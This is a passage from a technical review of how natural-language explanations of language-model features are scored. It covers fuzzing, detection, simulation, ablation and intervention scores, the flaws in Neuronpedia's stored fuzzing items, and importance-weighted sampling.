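The explanation "verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.43 in detection but 0.9 in fuzzing. In fuzzing, the scorer sees "is" already marked and only has to judge whether that word fits the explanation. Activation strength also matters again, because the pipeline needs a rule for which firing tokens to mark.

### From marks to a score

In the version by Paulo and colleagues, the prompt has the same form as in detection, but some tokens in each excerpt are marked with delimiters, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. An excerpt passes only if every marked token fits. The scorer is not asked about the unmarked tokens.

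The solved examples reuse the detection prompt's explanation about American football positions. One excerpt is about offensive line coaches, but the marks are on "about" and "men", so the correct answer is 0. Another has marks on "running backs" and on the "end" of "Defensive end", and the correct answer is 1. In the detection prompt, a defensive end is a mismatch for the same explanation, so the two prompts give the scorer different standards of strictness.

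In correctly marked excerpts, the marks are on tokens where the feature fires. Versions of the score differ in where the wrong marks go. EleutherAI's first version drew seven excerpts in which the feature fired from each activation decile. It marked five correctly and, in the other two, marked random tokens where the feature did not fire. By default, EleutherAI's later code puts the wrong marks in excerpts where the feature does not fire at all, but the original method is still an option. Neuronpedia's version of the score, *eleuther_fuzz*, also marks random tokens in excerpts where the feature does not fire.

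Fuzzing is usually scored by balanced accuracy. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, the median fuzzing score was about 0.76 for explanations and 0.51 for randomly assigned ones. Scores based on AUC can differ considerably. When Chen ran the commercial model Jev as a fuzzing scorer on 50 features, its balanced accuracy was 0.797 but its AUC was 0.949. Jev usually gave correctly marked excerpts a higher probability than wrongly marked ones, but a cut-off of 0.5 did not separate the two groups well.

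### How the marking rule treats weak activations

As in detection, the choice of firing excerpts determines how much weight each part of the activation range gets. Neuronpedia lists the same decile sampling as Paulo and colleagues. Fuzzing also requires choosing which tokens to mark in each excerpt. According to Chen's reconstruction of Neuronpedia's code, the code marks only tokens whose activation is at least 0.3 times the highest activation in the excerpt.

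Suppose an excerpt contains "hospital" with an activation of 10, and "nurse" and "dose" with activations of 1 each. The cut-off is 3, so only "hospital" is marked. PEAK, "the word hospital", fits every marked token and passes. A rule that marked every token with a non-zero activation would mark all three words, and PEAK would fail because it fits only one.

The cut-off varies by excerpt. If "nurse" is the only token that fires in a passage, with an activation of 1, the cut-off is 0.3 and "nurse" is marked. A weak activation is therefore excluded from the test only when the same excerpt contains a much stronger one.

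To see how the two choices combine, suppose that every "hospital" shares its excerpt with two weaker medical words and that each of the other 700 weaker words is the only firing word in its excerpt. The feature then has 800 firing excerpts, an eighth of which contain "hospital". The table applies to a scorer that takes each explanation literally, with at least two random marks in each silent excerpt.

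| Explanation | Top excerpts, marks at 0.3 of maximum | Top excerpts, every firing token marked | Whole range, marks at 0.3 of maximum | Whole range, every firing token marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEAK | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| ALL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BROAD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Medical words other than hospital" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

On top excerpts, changing only the marking rule takes PEAK from a perfect score to chance. The rule matters much less when the excerpts cover the whole activation range, because most of them contain no strong activation to base the cut-off on.

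Every marked token must fit the explanation, so if every firing token were marked, a single stray activation, however weak, could fail an explanation that is otherwise good. Marking every firing token would also penalize features that fire often within a passage. If an explanation fits each marked token with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it passes 81% of excerpts with two marks but only 39% of those with nine. These are reasonable arguments for a cut-off. EleutherAI used a similar optional cut-off when marking excerpts for the explainer, to make the important tokens easier to see when a feature fires often within a passage.

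But the cut-off leaves many firing tokens unmarked. In Neuronpedia's stored tests of GPT-2 small features, firing excerpts had 1.9 marks on average, and Chen's figures imply an average of 2.6 to 3.6 firing tokens, so roughly a quarter to a half of the firing tokens had no mark. The longer excerpts used for a set of Gemma features averaged 9.2 marks for about 19 firing tokens.

### Random marks rarely expose an over-broad explanation

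BROAD scores 1.00 in every column, although half of the tokens it covers are false alarms. In detection, one fitting token in a silent excerpt is enough for a false alarm, so BROAD's score falls to 0.86 on 32-token excerpts. In fuzzing, a false alarm requires every marked token to fit. Let b be the share of silent tokens that fit an over-broad explanation and n the number of marks in a silent excerpt. If the fitting tokens are scattered at random, the scorer wrongly accepts the excerpt with probability bⁿ.

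For BROAD, b is about 1%, so a scorer shown two randomly marked tokens would accept about 1 silent excerpt in 10,000. Fuzzing is the more lenient of the two tests towards explanations that cover too much, even though it looks stricter because it works on single tokens.

When the wrong marks are in excerpts where the feature doesn't fire, the scorer can also answer from the subject of the passage. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature explained as "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters". The explanation scored 0.97 in fuzzing and 0.19 in simulation. The simulator had to decide which parts of each web address made the feature fire. The fuzzing scorer saw marks either on a link or on text that was most likely not a link, so it could answer correctly without knowing which part of the link mattered.

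Wrong marks on other parts of the same address would have tested that. EleutherAI originally arranged the marks this way. When its researchers inspected individual features, they found that fuzzing mostly agreed with detection on correctly marked excerpts, but that the scorer "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples". They suspected that the task was too hard, which worried them because the wrong marks were on random tokens. They suggested, among other things, replacing a firing token with a synonym on which the feature does not fire. For the invented feature, one of BROAD's false alarms would replace "nurse", and BROAD would then lose points.

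### Answering from the marks alone

Chen found that a simple rule can score almost perfectly on Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests without using the explanation or the text. The main sample covers 500 random features of a GPT-2 small SAE, with 1,001 runs by language-model scorers. Each run has 20 firing excerpts and 5 silent ones, far fewer than Neuronpedia's stated settings specify. With so few silent excerpts, one mistake on a silent excerpt lowers the score by 0.10.

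Neuronpedia cut most of these excerpts to 17 tokens around their strongest activation, and 91.3% of those with any activation have their peak on the centre token. The code always marks the peak. In excerpts with no activation, it chooses positions at random but resets the random-number generator each time, so the marks keep landing in the same places and almost never on the centre. A rule that accepts only excerpts with a marked centre token reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language-model scorers averaged 0.838, with 0.864 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.812 for Llama 3.1 70B.

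The number of marks also helps reveal which excerpts are silent, because the code treats weak activations differently in the two kinds of excerpt. In firing excerpts, it marks only the tokens above the cut-off. In silent excerpts, it marks as many tokens as fire in the average firing excerpt, weak ones included, rounded up. If every firing excerpt were like the one with activations of 10, 1 and 1, each would have one mark and each silent excerpt would have three. In the GPT-2 tests, firing excerpts averaged 1.9 marks and silent excerpts 3.6, although Neuronpedia describes the proportions as the same. A rule that rejects excerpts with the number of marks used in silent excerpts and accepts the rest scores 0.969.

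Other sets of test items have similar flaws in different places. The last set in the table comes from delphi, EleutherAI's current software. Delphi doesn't centre its excerpts by default, but in silent excerpts it still always marks the 25th of 32 tokens, which is where the peak would be if the excerpts were centred.

| Test items | What the rule checks | Rule's score | Language-model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
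| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small, 500 features | Centre token marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| | Number of marks | 0.969 | |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B, 12 features | Centre token marked | 0.552 | 0.794 |
| | Number of marks | 0.981 | |
| delphi, default settings, 50 features | 25th token unmarked | 0.978 | Not run |
| | Number of marks | 0.944 | |

The score of any such rule depends only on how the placement of marks differs between the two groups. The centre rule's 0.979 means that the share of excerpts with a marked centre is 0.958 higher among firing excerpts than among silent ones. Chen proves that no rule based only on the marks can score above (1 + D)/2, where D is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any set of mark patterns. If the marks follow the same distribution in both groups, D is zero and every such rule scores 0.5. Chen works out how to build silent excerpts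 whose marks match that distribution but has not tested any.

Centring excerpts on the peak affects how weak activations are tested, even if no scorer exploits it. When "nurse" comes within eight tokens of "hospital", the excerpt is centred on "hospital" and the cut-off leaves "nurse" unmarked. An excerpt is centred on "nurse" only when nothing stronger is nearby, and only if the pipeline samples passages with such a low maximum. Most firing items therefore test whether the explanation fits the strongest token in a neighbourhood. If a feature's weak activations cluster around its strong ones, an explanation of the peaks can score well even when it misses most of the firings.

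The stored runs don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the current code of Neuronpedia's scorer and had to infer the exact version. A wrong guess about the random-number generator would change only the positions of marks in silent excerpts, and the counting rule doesn't depend on positions. If those positions were fully random, 3.6 marks among 17 tokens would land on the centre about a fifth of the time. The centre rule's score would then fall to 0.880, and it would beat the stored scorers on 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is no clear advantage.

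There is also no good evidence that the language models used the centre mark. In a set of 50 features, three scorers each judged 16 excerpts in which the centre mark pointed to the wrong answer. They accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 excerpts where the feature fired but the centre was unmarked, and rejected all 5 where the feature did not fire but the centre was marked. The sample is small, but a scorer that followed the mark would have got all 16 wrong. It is less clear whether the models used the number of marks. Scorers tended to do better on features where the counting rule did better, with rank correlations of about 0.3, but this could also reflect how sharply those features fire.

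Another check is to score randomly assigned explanations, because a scorer that relied on the marks would do equally well with a wrong explanation. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, such explanations scored no better than guessing, though their items may not have had the same flaws as Neuronpedia's. A score of 0.84 on Neuronpedia's items is hard to interpret without the same comparison.

### Agreement with simulation, detection and human ratings

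Paulo and colleagues scored 800 explanations of Gemma 2 9B features in several ways, using the same decile sampling as in their detection tests. Llama 3.1 70B scored the explanations for all three methods in the table.

| Pair of scores | Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing and simulation | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Fuzzing and detection | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Detection and simulation | 0.44 | 0.46 |

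Fuzzing scores track simulation scores much more closely than detection scores do. By squared Pearson correlation, fuzzing scores account for about 55% of the variation in simulation scores, and detection scores for about 21%. This fits Paulo and colleagues' view that simulation mostly consists of finding the few tokens with non-zero activations.

The choice of scorer model affects these numbers a little. On a subset of 100 features, replacing Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator raised simulation's rank correlation with fuzzing from 0.69 to 0.75 and with detection from 0.31 to 0.38. The choice of excerpts probably matters more. These simulation scores used excerpts from the whole activation range, whereas OpenAI used top-and-random samples, so the 0.75 correlation may not apply to OpenAI's version of simulation.

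These correlations compare explanations of different features. A feature with a clear trigger tends to do well on every test, and one with a confusing pattern tends to do badly, which is enough to produce a high correlation. Two highly correlated scores can still rank explanations of the same feature differently. PEAK scores higher than ALL in simulation on ordinary text (0.96 against 0.57), but lower with fuzzing over the whole range (0.56 against 1.00).

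EleutherAI's earlier results on GPT-2 were less consistent. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.61 with simulation. For explanations written from randomly sampled excerpts, fuzzing and detection were not correlated. This may be partly because the wrong marks in those earlier tests were in firing excerpts, where the scorer struggled.

Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with human judgements. People rated how well 81 explanations matched particular texts, about 700 in total, on a four-point scale from "not related" to a full description of the tokens' activation. The Spearman correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. With only 81 explanations, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.60 is roughly 0.43 to 0.73, so fuzzing's lead could be due to chance. The raters' task was also similar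 to fuzzing, since they saw a text with active tokens and judged whether the explanation fitted. The ratings are therefore better evidence that language models can stand in for people on this task than that fuzzing weights weak activations correctly.

van der Ben and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about fuzzing. They had a language model reword each explanation three times without changing its meaning, then scored all the versions on the same text. Their measure of reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features.

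| Score | Reliability under rewording, Pythia-160M | Reliability under rewording, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Changing the explainer also affected fuzzing scores more than detection or simulation scores. When the researchers instead redrew the excerpts shown to the explainer, fuzzing was the most reliable score they tested, but its reliability was still poor, at 0.35 and 0.16.

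Their version of fuzzing uses token-level judgements on each feature's most strongly activating excerpts, a setup similar to the one EleutherAI's scorer couldn't handle. If the scorer is close to guessing on wrongly marked excerpts, small changes in wording could easily change its answers. This would explain why reliability was low here even though Paulo and colleagues found good agreement with human ratings, but nobody has compared the two versions on the same features.

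### When fuzzing and detection disagree

A high fuzzing score with a low detection score usually means that an explanation names the right kind of token but omits the context in which the feature fires. For example, with the feature that fires on "is", the scorer could recognize the marked "is" as a linking verb and accept it. In excerpts where the feature did not fire, the random marks seldom fell on linking verbs, so the scorer could reject them.

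The gap is larger when an explanation also fits common tokens. Suppose an explanation fits every token on which a feature fires, but also 1 in 30 silent tokens. If one random token is marked in each silent excerpt, the explanation's fuzzing score is 0.98. But about two thirds of silent 32-token excerpts contain at least one fitting token, so its detection score is only 0.67. An engineer who used this explanation to predict when the feature fires would get false alarms in most passages, and the fuzzing score would barely reflect them.

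An explanation that identifies the passage but not the token typically shows the opposite pattern, scoring high in detection and low in fuzzing. For example, "the word 'the' in medical text" does well in detection but scores about 0.50 in fuzzing, because the marked word is "hospital" or "nurse" and the explanation fits neither.

An explanation that misses weak activations can produce the same pattern. On top excerpts that contain "hospital" and two weaker medical words, PEAK scores 1.00 in detection because "hospital" alone is enough to accept the excerpt. If the pipeline marks every firing token, PEAK scores only 0.50 in fuzzing, and the gap shows that the explanation leaves out part of what the feature responds to. With Neuronpedia's cut-off at 0.3 of the maximum, both scores are 1.00.

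## Intervention scoring: judging an explanation by what the feature causes

Intervention scoring tests an explanation against the feature's effect on the model's output. How much weak activations count in the score depends on the value the experimenter gives the feature.

### Running the model on simulated activations

Bills and colleagues proposed ablation scoring alongside their correlation score. GPT-4 predicts a neuron's activations from the explanation, as in ordinary simulation. The experimenter then runs the subject model with the predicted activations in place of the real ones. If the predictions are good, the model's output should hardly change. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula as

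ablation score = 1 − E[JSD(m(x, n = s(x)), m(x))] / E[JSD(m(x, n = μ), m(x))]

m(x) stands for the model's next-token probabilities on a text x. The numerator uses the model with neuron n set to the simulated activations s(x), and the denominator uses it with neuron n set to its mean activation μ on every token. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The formula averages it over the tokens of each text, and E is the average over texts. A perfect simulation scores 1, one no better than always predicting the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

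The scale of the predictions matters here, although it doesn't affect a correlation. If the simulator predicted 10 for every medical word, the model would run with ten times the right activation on 900 tokens. OpenAI's calibration step is meant to prevent this by rescaling the predictions. As Oikarinen and Weng describe it, the step gives the predictions the same mean as the true activations, and a spread equal to the true spread multiplied by the correlation r. When the correlation is low, the predictions shrink towards the mean and disrupt the model less.

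Atkinson and Feucht call ablation scoring the gold standard in the OpenAI work. The OpenAI team found that correlation scoring, which takes less compute, is a reasonable proxy for it.

### Why ablation scores resemble squared correlations

Let e be the simulated activation minus the true one on some token. The divergence is never negative and is zero when e is zero, so it has its minimum there. A smooth curve is flat at its minimum, so for small errors the divergence is about c × e², where c measures how sensitive the output is to the activation on that token.

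Suppose c is the same everywhere and errors on different tokens don't interact. Then c cancels from the fraction, leaving

score ≈ 1 − Σ(s − a)² / Σ(a − μ)²

where a is the true activation and s the simulated one. OpenAI's rescaling turns the predictions into the best straight-line fit to the activations, and such a fit leaves a share 1 − r² of their variation unexplained. The ablation score is then r².

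On ordinary text, the ablation scores are about 0.92 for PEAK, 0.33 for ALL and 0.16 for BROAD. Ablation scoring uses all of the feature's natural activations, including weak ones, but weights them by their squares, as the Pearson correlation does. PEAK's correlation is 1.7 times ALL's, and its ablation score is 2.8 times ALL's.

### When some tokens matter more than others

How much a wrong activation changes a real model's output depends partly on how certain the model is of the next token. The error barely changes the output when the model is almost certain, but can have a large effect when two continuations are close in probability.

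If the output were ten times as sensitive on the invented feature's 900 weaker words as on all other tokens, PEAK's score would fall to 0.53 and ALL's to 0.26. Unequal sensitivity can reverse this ranking, but with OpenAI's rescaling, ALL would overtake PEAK only if the output were more than about 42 times as sensitive on those words.

The approximation also fails for large errors. The Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69, so it must level off as errors grow. Missing an activation of 10 may therefore cause much less than 100 times the divergence caused by missing an activation of 1. If the divergence grew only in proportion to the error, the score would follow summed activation, and PEAK's share of the feature would be 53% instead of 92%.

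Oikarinen and Weng put simulated activations into the last block of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and measured the absolute change in the network's loss (its prediction error) instead of the divergence. The loss can rise or fall when an activation changes, so it is not usually at its minimum at the true activation. A small error in the simulated activation should therefore change the loss roughly in proportion to the size of the error.

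The score should therefore be about 1 minus the ratio of the average absolute error to the activations' average absolute distance from their mean. If the errors and these distances have similarly shaped distributions, that comes to 1 − √(1 − r²), or about half of r² when r is low. The table compares this estimate with the scores for three older ways of writing explanations and two versions of Oikarinen and Weng's weighted lists of concepts.

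| Source of the explanations | Average correlation | 1 − √(1 − r²) | Average ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.004 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| Weighted concepts, from labels | 0.292 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| Weighted concepts, from an image-text model | 0.377 | 0.074 | 0.073 |

The estimate is close for the better methods and too low for the others. Part of the gap probably comes from squaring an average correlation, which understates the average of the squares when neurons differ a lot. Oikarinen and Weng report a clear quadratic relation between the two scores, so a correlation predicts an ablation score, at least in this network. They also note that most explanations in the OpenAI study had ablation scores very close to 0 on random text, which is what squaring those neurons' low correlations would produce.

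On the invented feature, a score based on absolute errors would give PEAK and ALL the same 0.76, because each has errors totaling 900. PEAK is wrong by 1 on each of 900 words. ALL does best by predicting 1 for every medical word, which makes it wrong by 9 on each of the 100 occurrences of "hospital". Even always predicting zero would score 0.49, because the mean activation used for comparison is slightly wrong on all 99,000 silent tokens. A small change in how the experimenter measures the output is enough to erase PEAK's lead.

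### Replacing many features at once

A false alarm on one feature does little harm, but Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* that the harm adds up when simulated values replace thousands of features together. They replaced one block of neurons in Pythia-160M, a small language model, with a transcoder of 32,768 features, of which 32 are active on any token. Llama 3 8B then predicted each feature's activation from its explanation.

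The predictions were far too high, so the researchers adjusted each feature's predictions to match the distribution of its true activations, which set most predictions to zero. Even then, the model did about as badly as when the transcoder's output was set to zero. Its loss matched that of a Pythia model 10–15% of the way through training. Without the adjustment, the model performed as if it had barely been trained.

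Paulo and Belrose blame false alarms for most of the failure. If the simulator correctly rejected 99% of inactive features, it would still predict about 320 active features per token, ten times the real number. In their pipeline, it rejected only about 80%. The adjustment removed many of the false alarms but also set some correct predictions to zero.

BROAD wrongly fires on 1% of silent tokens, the same error rate as in the 99% example, and its balanced accuracy was 0.995. A set of explanations that all scored this well in detection could still be useless for running the model. A stronger simulator might make fewer false alarms from the same explanations than the small model used here.

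### Swapping activations between inputs

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* uses interchange interventions, which replace a neuron's activation on one input with the value it takes on another. Suppose a neuron's explanation is "years". GPT-2 XL reads "The year after 2023 is" and would normally continue with 2024. The experimenter records the neuron's activation on "The year after 2000 is" and gives the neuron that value while the model reads the sentence about 2023. If the neuron carries the year through to the output, the model should now answer 2001. The score is the share of input pairs for which the answer changes as expected.

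The researchers wrote two tasks for each of several common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations. These concepts cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations. In one task the model converts miles to kilometres, and in another it names a country's capital. GPT-2 XL could already solve every task, so a failed swap would not simply mean that the model couldn't do the task. Each test used 256 pairs of inputs.

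They swapped groups of neurons as well as single ones, choosing those whose explanations matched the concept and had the highest scores. For comparison, they also swapped neurons picked at random, and neurons that activated strongly on the concept's tokens and weakly on others.

On most tasks, the neurons chosen by explanation had no more effect than random ones. On numbers they had more effect than random neurons, but far less than neurons chosen by their activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked a concept accounted for 80% of the effect. So the layer contained neurons that mattered, and these could be identified from their activations, but GPT-4's explanations did not identify them. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

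Interchange interventions use natural activations, but they can only have an effect when the activation differs between the two inputs. On the invented feature, swapping the values for "hospital" and "nurse" changes the activation by 9. Swapping those for "nurse" and "dose" leaves the activation the same, so the output cannot change, even though ALL describes both words correctly. Similarly, a neuron that fired equally strongly on every year would fail the year task, even though "years" would describe exactly when it fires. Both inputs in a pair came from text that fits the explanation, so the tests mostly show whether a neuron responds differently to different years.

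The score also leaves out small effects, so a swap that makes 2001 slightly more likely doesn't count unless 2001 becomes the model's answer. Weak activations therefore have little chance of affecting the score. The negative result is a good reason not to use these explanations to choose which neurons to edit. It is weaker evidence about whether the explanations describe when the neurons fire, which the same researchers tested separately in their audit of precision and recall.

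### Scoring the text that a push produces

Paulo and colleagues take a different approach and let the model write. They add a fixed amount to the feature's value, have the model continue a prompt, and check whether the explanation has become more likely in light of the result. Their score is

S = E[log p(z | i) − log p(z | g)]

where z is the explanation, i is text written under the intervention, g is text written normally from the same prompt, and E is the average over prompts. The probabilities come from another language model, Llama 3.1 8B. It reads the passage followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and the experimenters record how likely it thinks the explanation is to come next. If "medical words" has a probability of 0.001 after the normal text and 0.01 after the altered text, that pair adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the average.

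A strong enough push would make almost any feature look easy to explain. If it forced the model to write "hospital" over and over, "the word hospital" would get an excellent score whatever the feature normally did. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions only at equal strength, which they define as

σ = E[KL(p(x), p_I(x))]

Here p(x) is the model's normal next-token distribution after prompt x, and p_I(x) is the distribution under the intervention. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. For each feature, the intervention is adjusted until the divergence is within 10% of a chosen value.

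Pushing every feature by the same amount would not be a fair substitute. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) applied a range of pushes to SAE features in a nine-billion-parameter model. Even at the largest push, 2.7% of the features at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 had not responded.

### Why weak activations drop out

Matching the divergence makes features comparable, but the size of the push then doesn't depend on how strongly the feature usually fires. Like the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change. Suppose an activation of 1 on "nurse" changes the output by a divergence of 0.001. Reaching a target of 0.1 would take a push of about 10, as large as the feature's peak, and reaching a target of 1 would take a push of about 32, more than three times that peak.

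Paulo and colleagues chose their prompts from the whole activation range, with equal numbers from each fifth. But they cut each prompt at the first token on which the feature fires and applied the same intervention from that token onwards, so the selection varied the contexts but not the strength of the intervention.

Other steering experiments set the size of the push in a similar way. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tries several multiples of a reference value, such as the feature's maximum activation, and keeps the one that works best. For the invented feature, 90% of natural firings correspond to a multiple of 0.1, but the procedure doesn't favour that multiple over a much larger one.

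An SAE feature always pushes the model's internal state in the same direction, and for very small changes, the effect grows nearly in proportion to the size of the push. But later layers do not respond in proportion to large changes, so a large push can produce behaviour that a small one does not. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives the example of a feature that fires strongly on "primary". At a high steering strength, the model repeated "school" over and over, as if completing "primary school" each time.

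Whether PEAK or ALL scores higher under a push depends on what the model writes. If it keeps mentioning hospitals, PEAK probably does better, and if it writes about nurses and doses, ALL does. The score doesn't count the 900 weak activations. The model could write the same text under the push whether the feature fires weakly on 9,000 words or on none.

Paulo and colleagues also ran a version that sets the feature to zero. This tests activations at their natural sizes, because each change is exactly as large as the activation it removes. It would subtract 1 on "nurse" and 10 on "hospital". Reporting the results of such an experiment separately for weak and strong activations would test more directly what the weak ones do.

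### Results on Gemma 2 9B

The main results come from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, Paulo and colleagues wrote a new explanation based only on the tokens that the intervention made more likely. As baselines, they used features from an SAE with random weights and explanations shuffled between features.

Real features scored higher than random directions, and the gap widened as the intervention got stronger. The proper explanations also scored higher than shuffled ones. The score therefore reflects a property of trained features, since strong interventions on random directions did not produce equally explainable text. But the clearest results came from the strongest interventions, which are furthest from a feature's usual weak activations.

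Intervention scores also rose in later layers, which are closer to the output. The effects of the random SAE's features were hard to explain even in those layers.

The intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features that did badly in fuzzing had effects that were, on average, a little easier to explain. Fuzzing tested a description of the text on which the feature fires, while intervention scoring tested a description of its effects. Because these are different explanations, the correlation doesn't show that an explanation that is good by one test tends to be bad by the other. The correlation was weak or absent in the early layers and in layer 41. All the intervention scores were low in the early layers, but the researchers could not explain the result in layer 41.

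### Features that are easier to describe by their effects

Paulo and colleagues suspect that some features get low fuzzing and detection scores because researchers describe the inputs that activate them instead of their effect on the model's output. One feature in layer 32 makes the model write words about reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next, and those places share no simple theme. Its detection score was only 0.6. To describe its inputs fully, an explainer would have to work out how the model predicts that a word about reputation is coming, but the word "reputation" is enough to describe its effect.

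This could also explain some weak activations that look like noise. If a feature fires more strongly when the model assigns a higher probability to a certain kind of word, a weak activation might reflect a small probability of that kind of word. Testing this possibility would require intervening at the feature's own weak values.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly for considering both the inputs that activate a feature and the outputs it promotes. One of their features fires on text about business and competition and promotes the concept of war. Neither behavior explains the feature alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

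Two methods describe a feature's effects using little compute and without using the feature's natural activations. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its internal state into token scores, then lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The other sets the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. A language model then writes a description from either list.

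The researchers compared these descriptions with ordinary ones based on activating text. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and a description passed if the first set had a higher average activation. This is a lenient test of weak activations, and PEAK, ALL and "medical words other than hospital" would all pass it. For the output test, a language model was given three sets of text, each written while a different feature was held at a high value, and had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

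Ordinary descriptions usually did better on the input test, and descriptions of effects did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining them generally worked best on both. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that the output test is fairly noisy, and that their methods may work poorly for features hard to express in single tokens, such as those that track position in a text.

The team also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 SAE features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests.

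| Relation between the input and effect descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| They describe different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The effect description is more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, found that a feature's input and output had different meanings for 70.7% of the features they could describe reliably. They illustrate this with a feature that fires on words about cats and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". Their system intervenes in text where the feature already fires, which keeps the context natural. By default, though, it intervenes at the token with the highest activation, so it still examines the feature mainly at its peaks.

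The separation between effects and natural activations is clearest for "dead" features, which never fire on any text in a dataset. Simulation, detection and fuzzing need examples of firing, so they cannot be applied to them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues could still describe the effects of such features in Gemma 2 2B. They then used the descriptions and the tokens the features promoted to write new prompts, which activated 62% of the dead features they sampled from the model's main internal state and 9% of those from its blocks of neurons. Many of the features that these prompts activated had descriptions that passed the output test.

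## Scoring on the full activation distribution

Computing the correlation over ordinary text would avoid the distortions of top-and-random sampling, but it takes a lot of text. If a feature fires on 1 token in 10,000, a random sample would need about 500,000 tokens to include 50 firings on average. Paulo and colleagues estimated that the cheaper form of simulation would cost $3,600 for 100,000 features with about 3,200 tokens each. At that rate, simulating the same features on 500,000 tokens each would cost about $560,000, nearly all of it for predictions on tokens where the feature is inactive.

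Getting a feature's true activations takes less compute than predicting them, because a single run of the subject model gives them for every feature. Researchers can therefore look at the true activations first and then choose which tokens to make predictions for.

### Weighting an uneven sample

One remedy is to sample some parts of the activation range more heavily than others and correct for this afterwards. Inverse-probability weighting does this by giving each sampled item a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection. If the sample includes one in five occurrences of "hospital", each sampled occurrence counts as five.

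The correlation then uses weighted sums throughout. With w for a token's weight, and ā and p̄ now weighted averages, it becomes

r = Σw(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σw(a − ā)² × Σw(p − p̄)²]

A sample of 100 tokens for the invented feature might look like this.

| Tokens | Number in 100,000 | Number in the sample | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hospital" | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Other medical words | 900 | 20 | 45 |
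| Silent tokens | 99,000 | 60 | 1,650 |

Without weights, PEAK scores 0.995 on this sample and ALL scores 0.69. With weights, they score 0.96 and 0.57, the same as on all 100,000 tokens.

The drawback is that each silent token in the sample now represents 1,650 others. BROAD gives a false alarm on about 1 in 99 silent tokens, so its score depends heavily on how many of these false alarms the sample includes.

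| False alarms among the 60 silent tokens | Chance | BROAD's weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 0.57 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.27 |

BROAD's true score is 0.40, and no sample of this size can produce it. The risk is even greater for PEAK, whose score drops from 0.96 to 0.22 if the simulator wrongly predicts a firing on one of the 60 silent tokens.

This problem is worse for rarer features. Suppose a feature always fires at the same strength, on 100 tokens in a million, and the sample has 40 firing tokens and 60 silent ones. A single false alarm in the sample would represent more than 16,000 false alarms per million tokens, and an otherwise perfect explanation would score 0.08.

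A larger random sample reduces the noise, and so does a better choice of silent tokens. A keyword search might find the 1,000 silent tokens that fit BROAD. If the sample took 20 of those, with a weight of 50 each, and 40 of the remaining 98,000, with a weight of 2,450 each, BROAD would score 0.40 every time. This method's weakness is its reliance on the search, since any false alarm the search missed would have a weight of 2,450 if sampled.

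### Anthropic's importance scores

*Towards Monosemanticity*, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, tested both uneven sampling and a correction for it. The researchers thought their earlier work had relied too much on the strongest examples, so they divided each feature's activation range into equal-width intervals and sampled from all of them.

Anthropic's Claude 2 wrote the explanations and predicted activations on 60 excerpts of nine tokens each. Six excerpts came from the top activation interval, two came from each of 12 other intervals, and ten were random. The other 20 contained a token from the feature's top examples, but in a different context, to test whether an explanation is too broad. For a feature that fires on "the" in text about machine learning, the explanation "the word the" would wrongly predict activations on these 20 excerpts.

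The main results are unweighted Spearman correlations, and SAE features scored much higher than neurons. In an appendix, Bricken and colleagues add weights, a method they call importance scoring. Each token from a random excerpt has a weight of 1. An excerpt from one of the intervals has a weight equal to the feature's activation frequency times that interval's share of the firings. For "hospital" in the invented feature, that is 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001.

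This formula leaves out the number of excerpts from each interval, which exact inverse-probability weights would include. With six occurrences of "hospital" and 90 random tokens, each "hospital" would have an exact weight of about 0.015. The random tokens have nearly all the weight under both methods.

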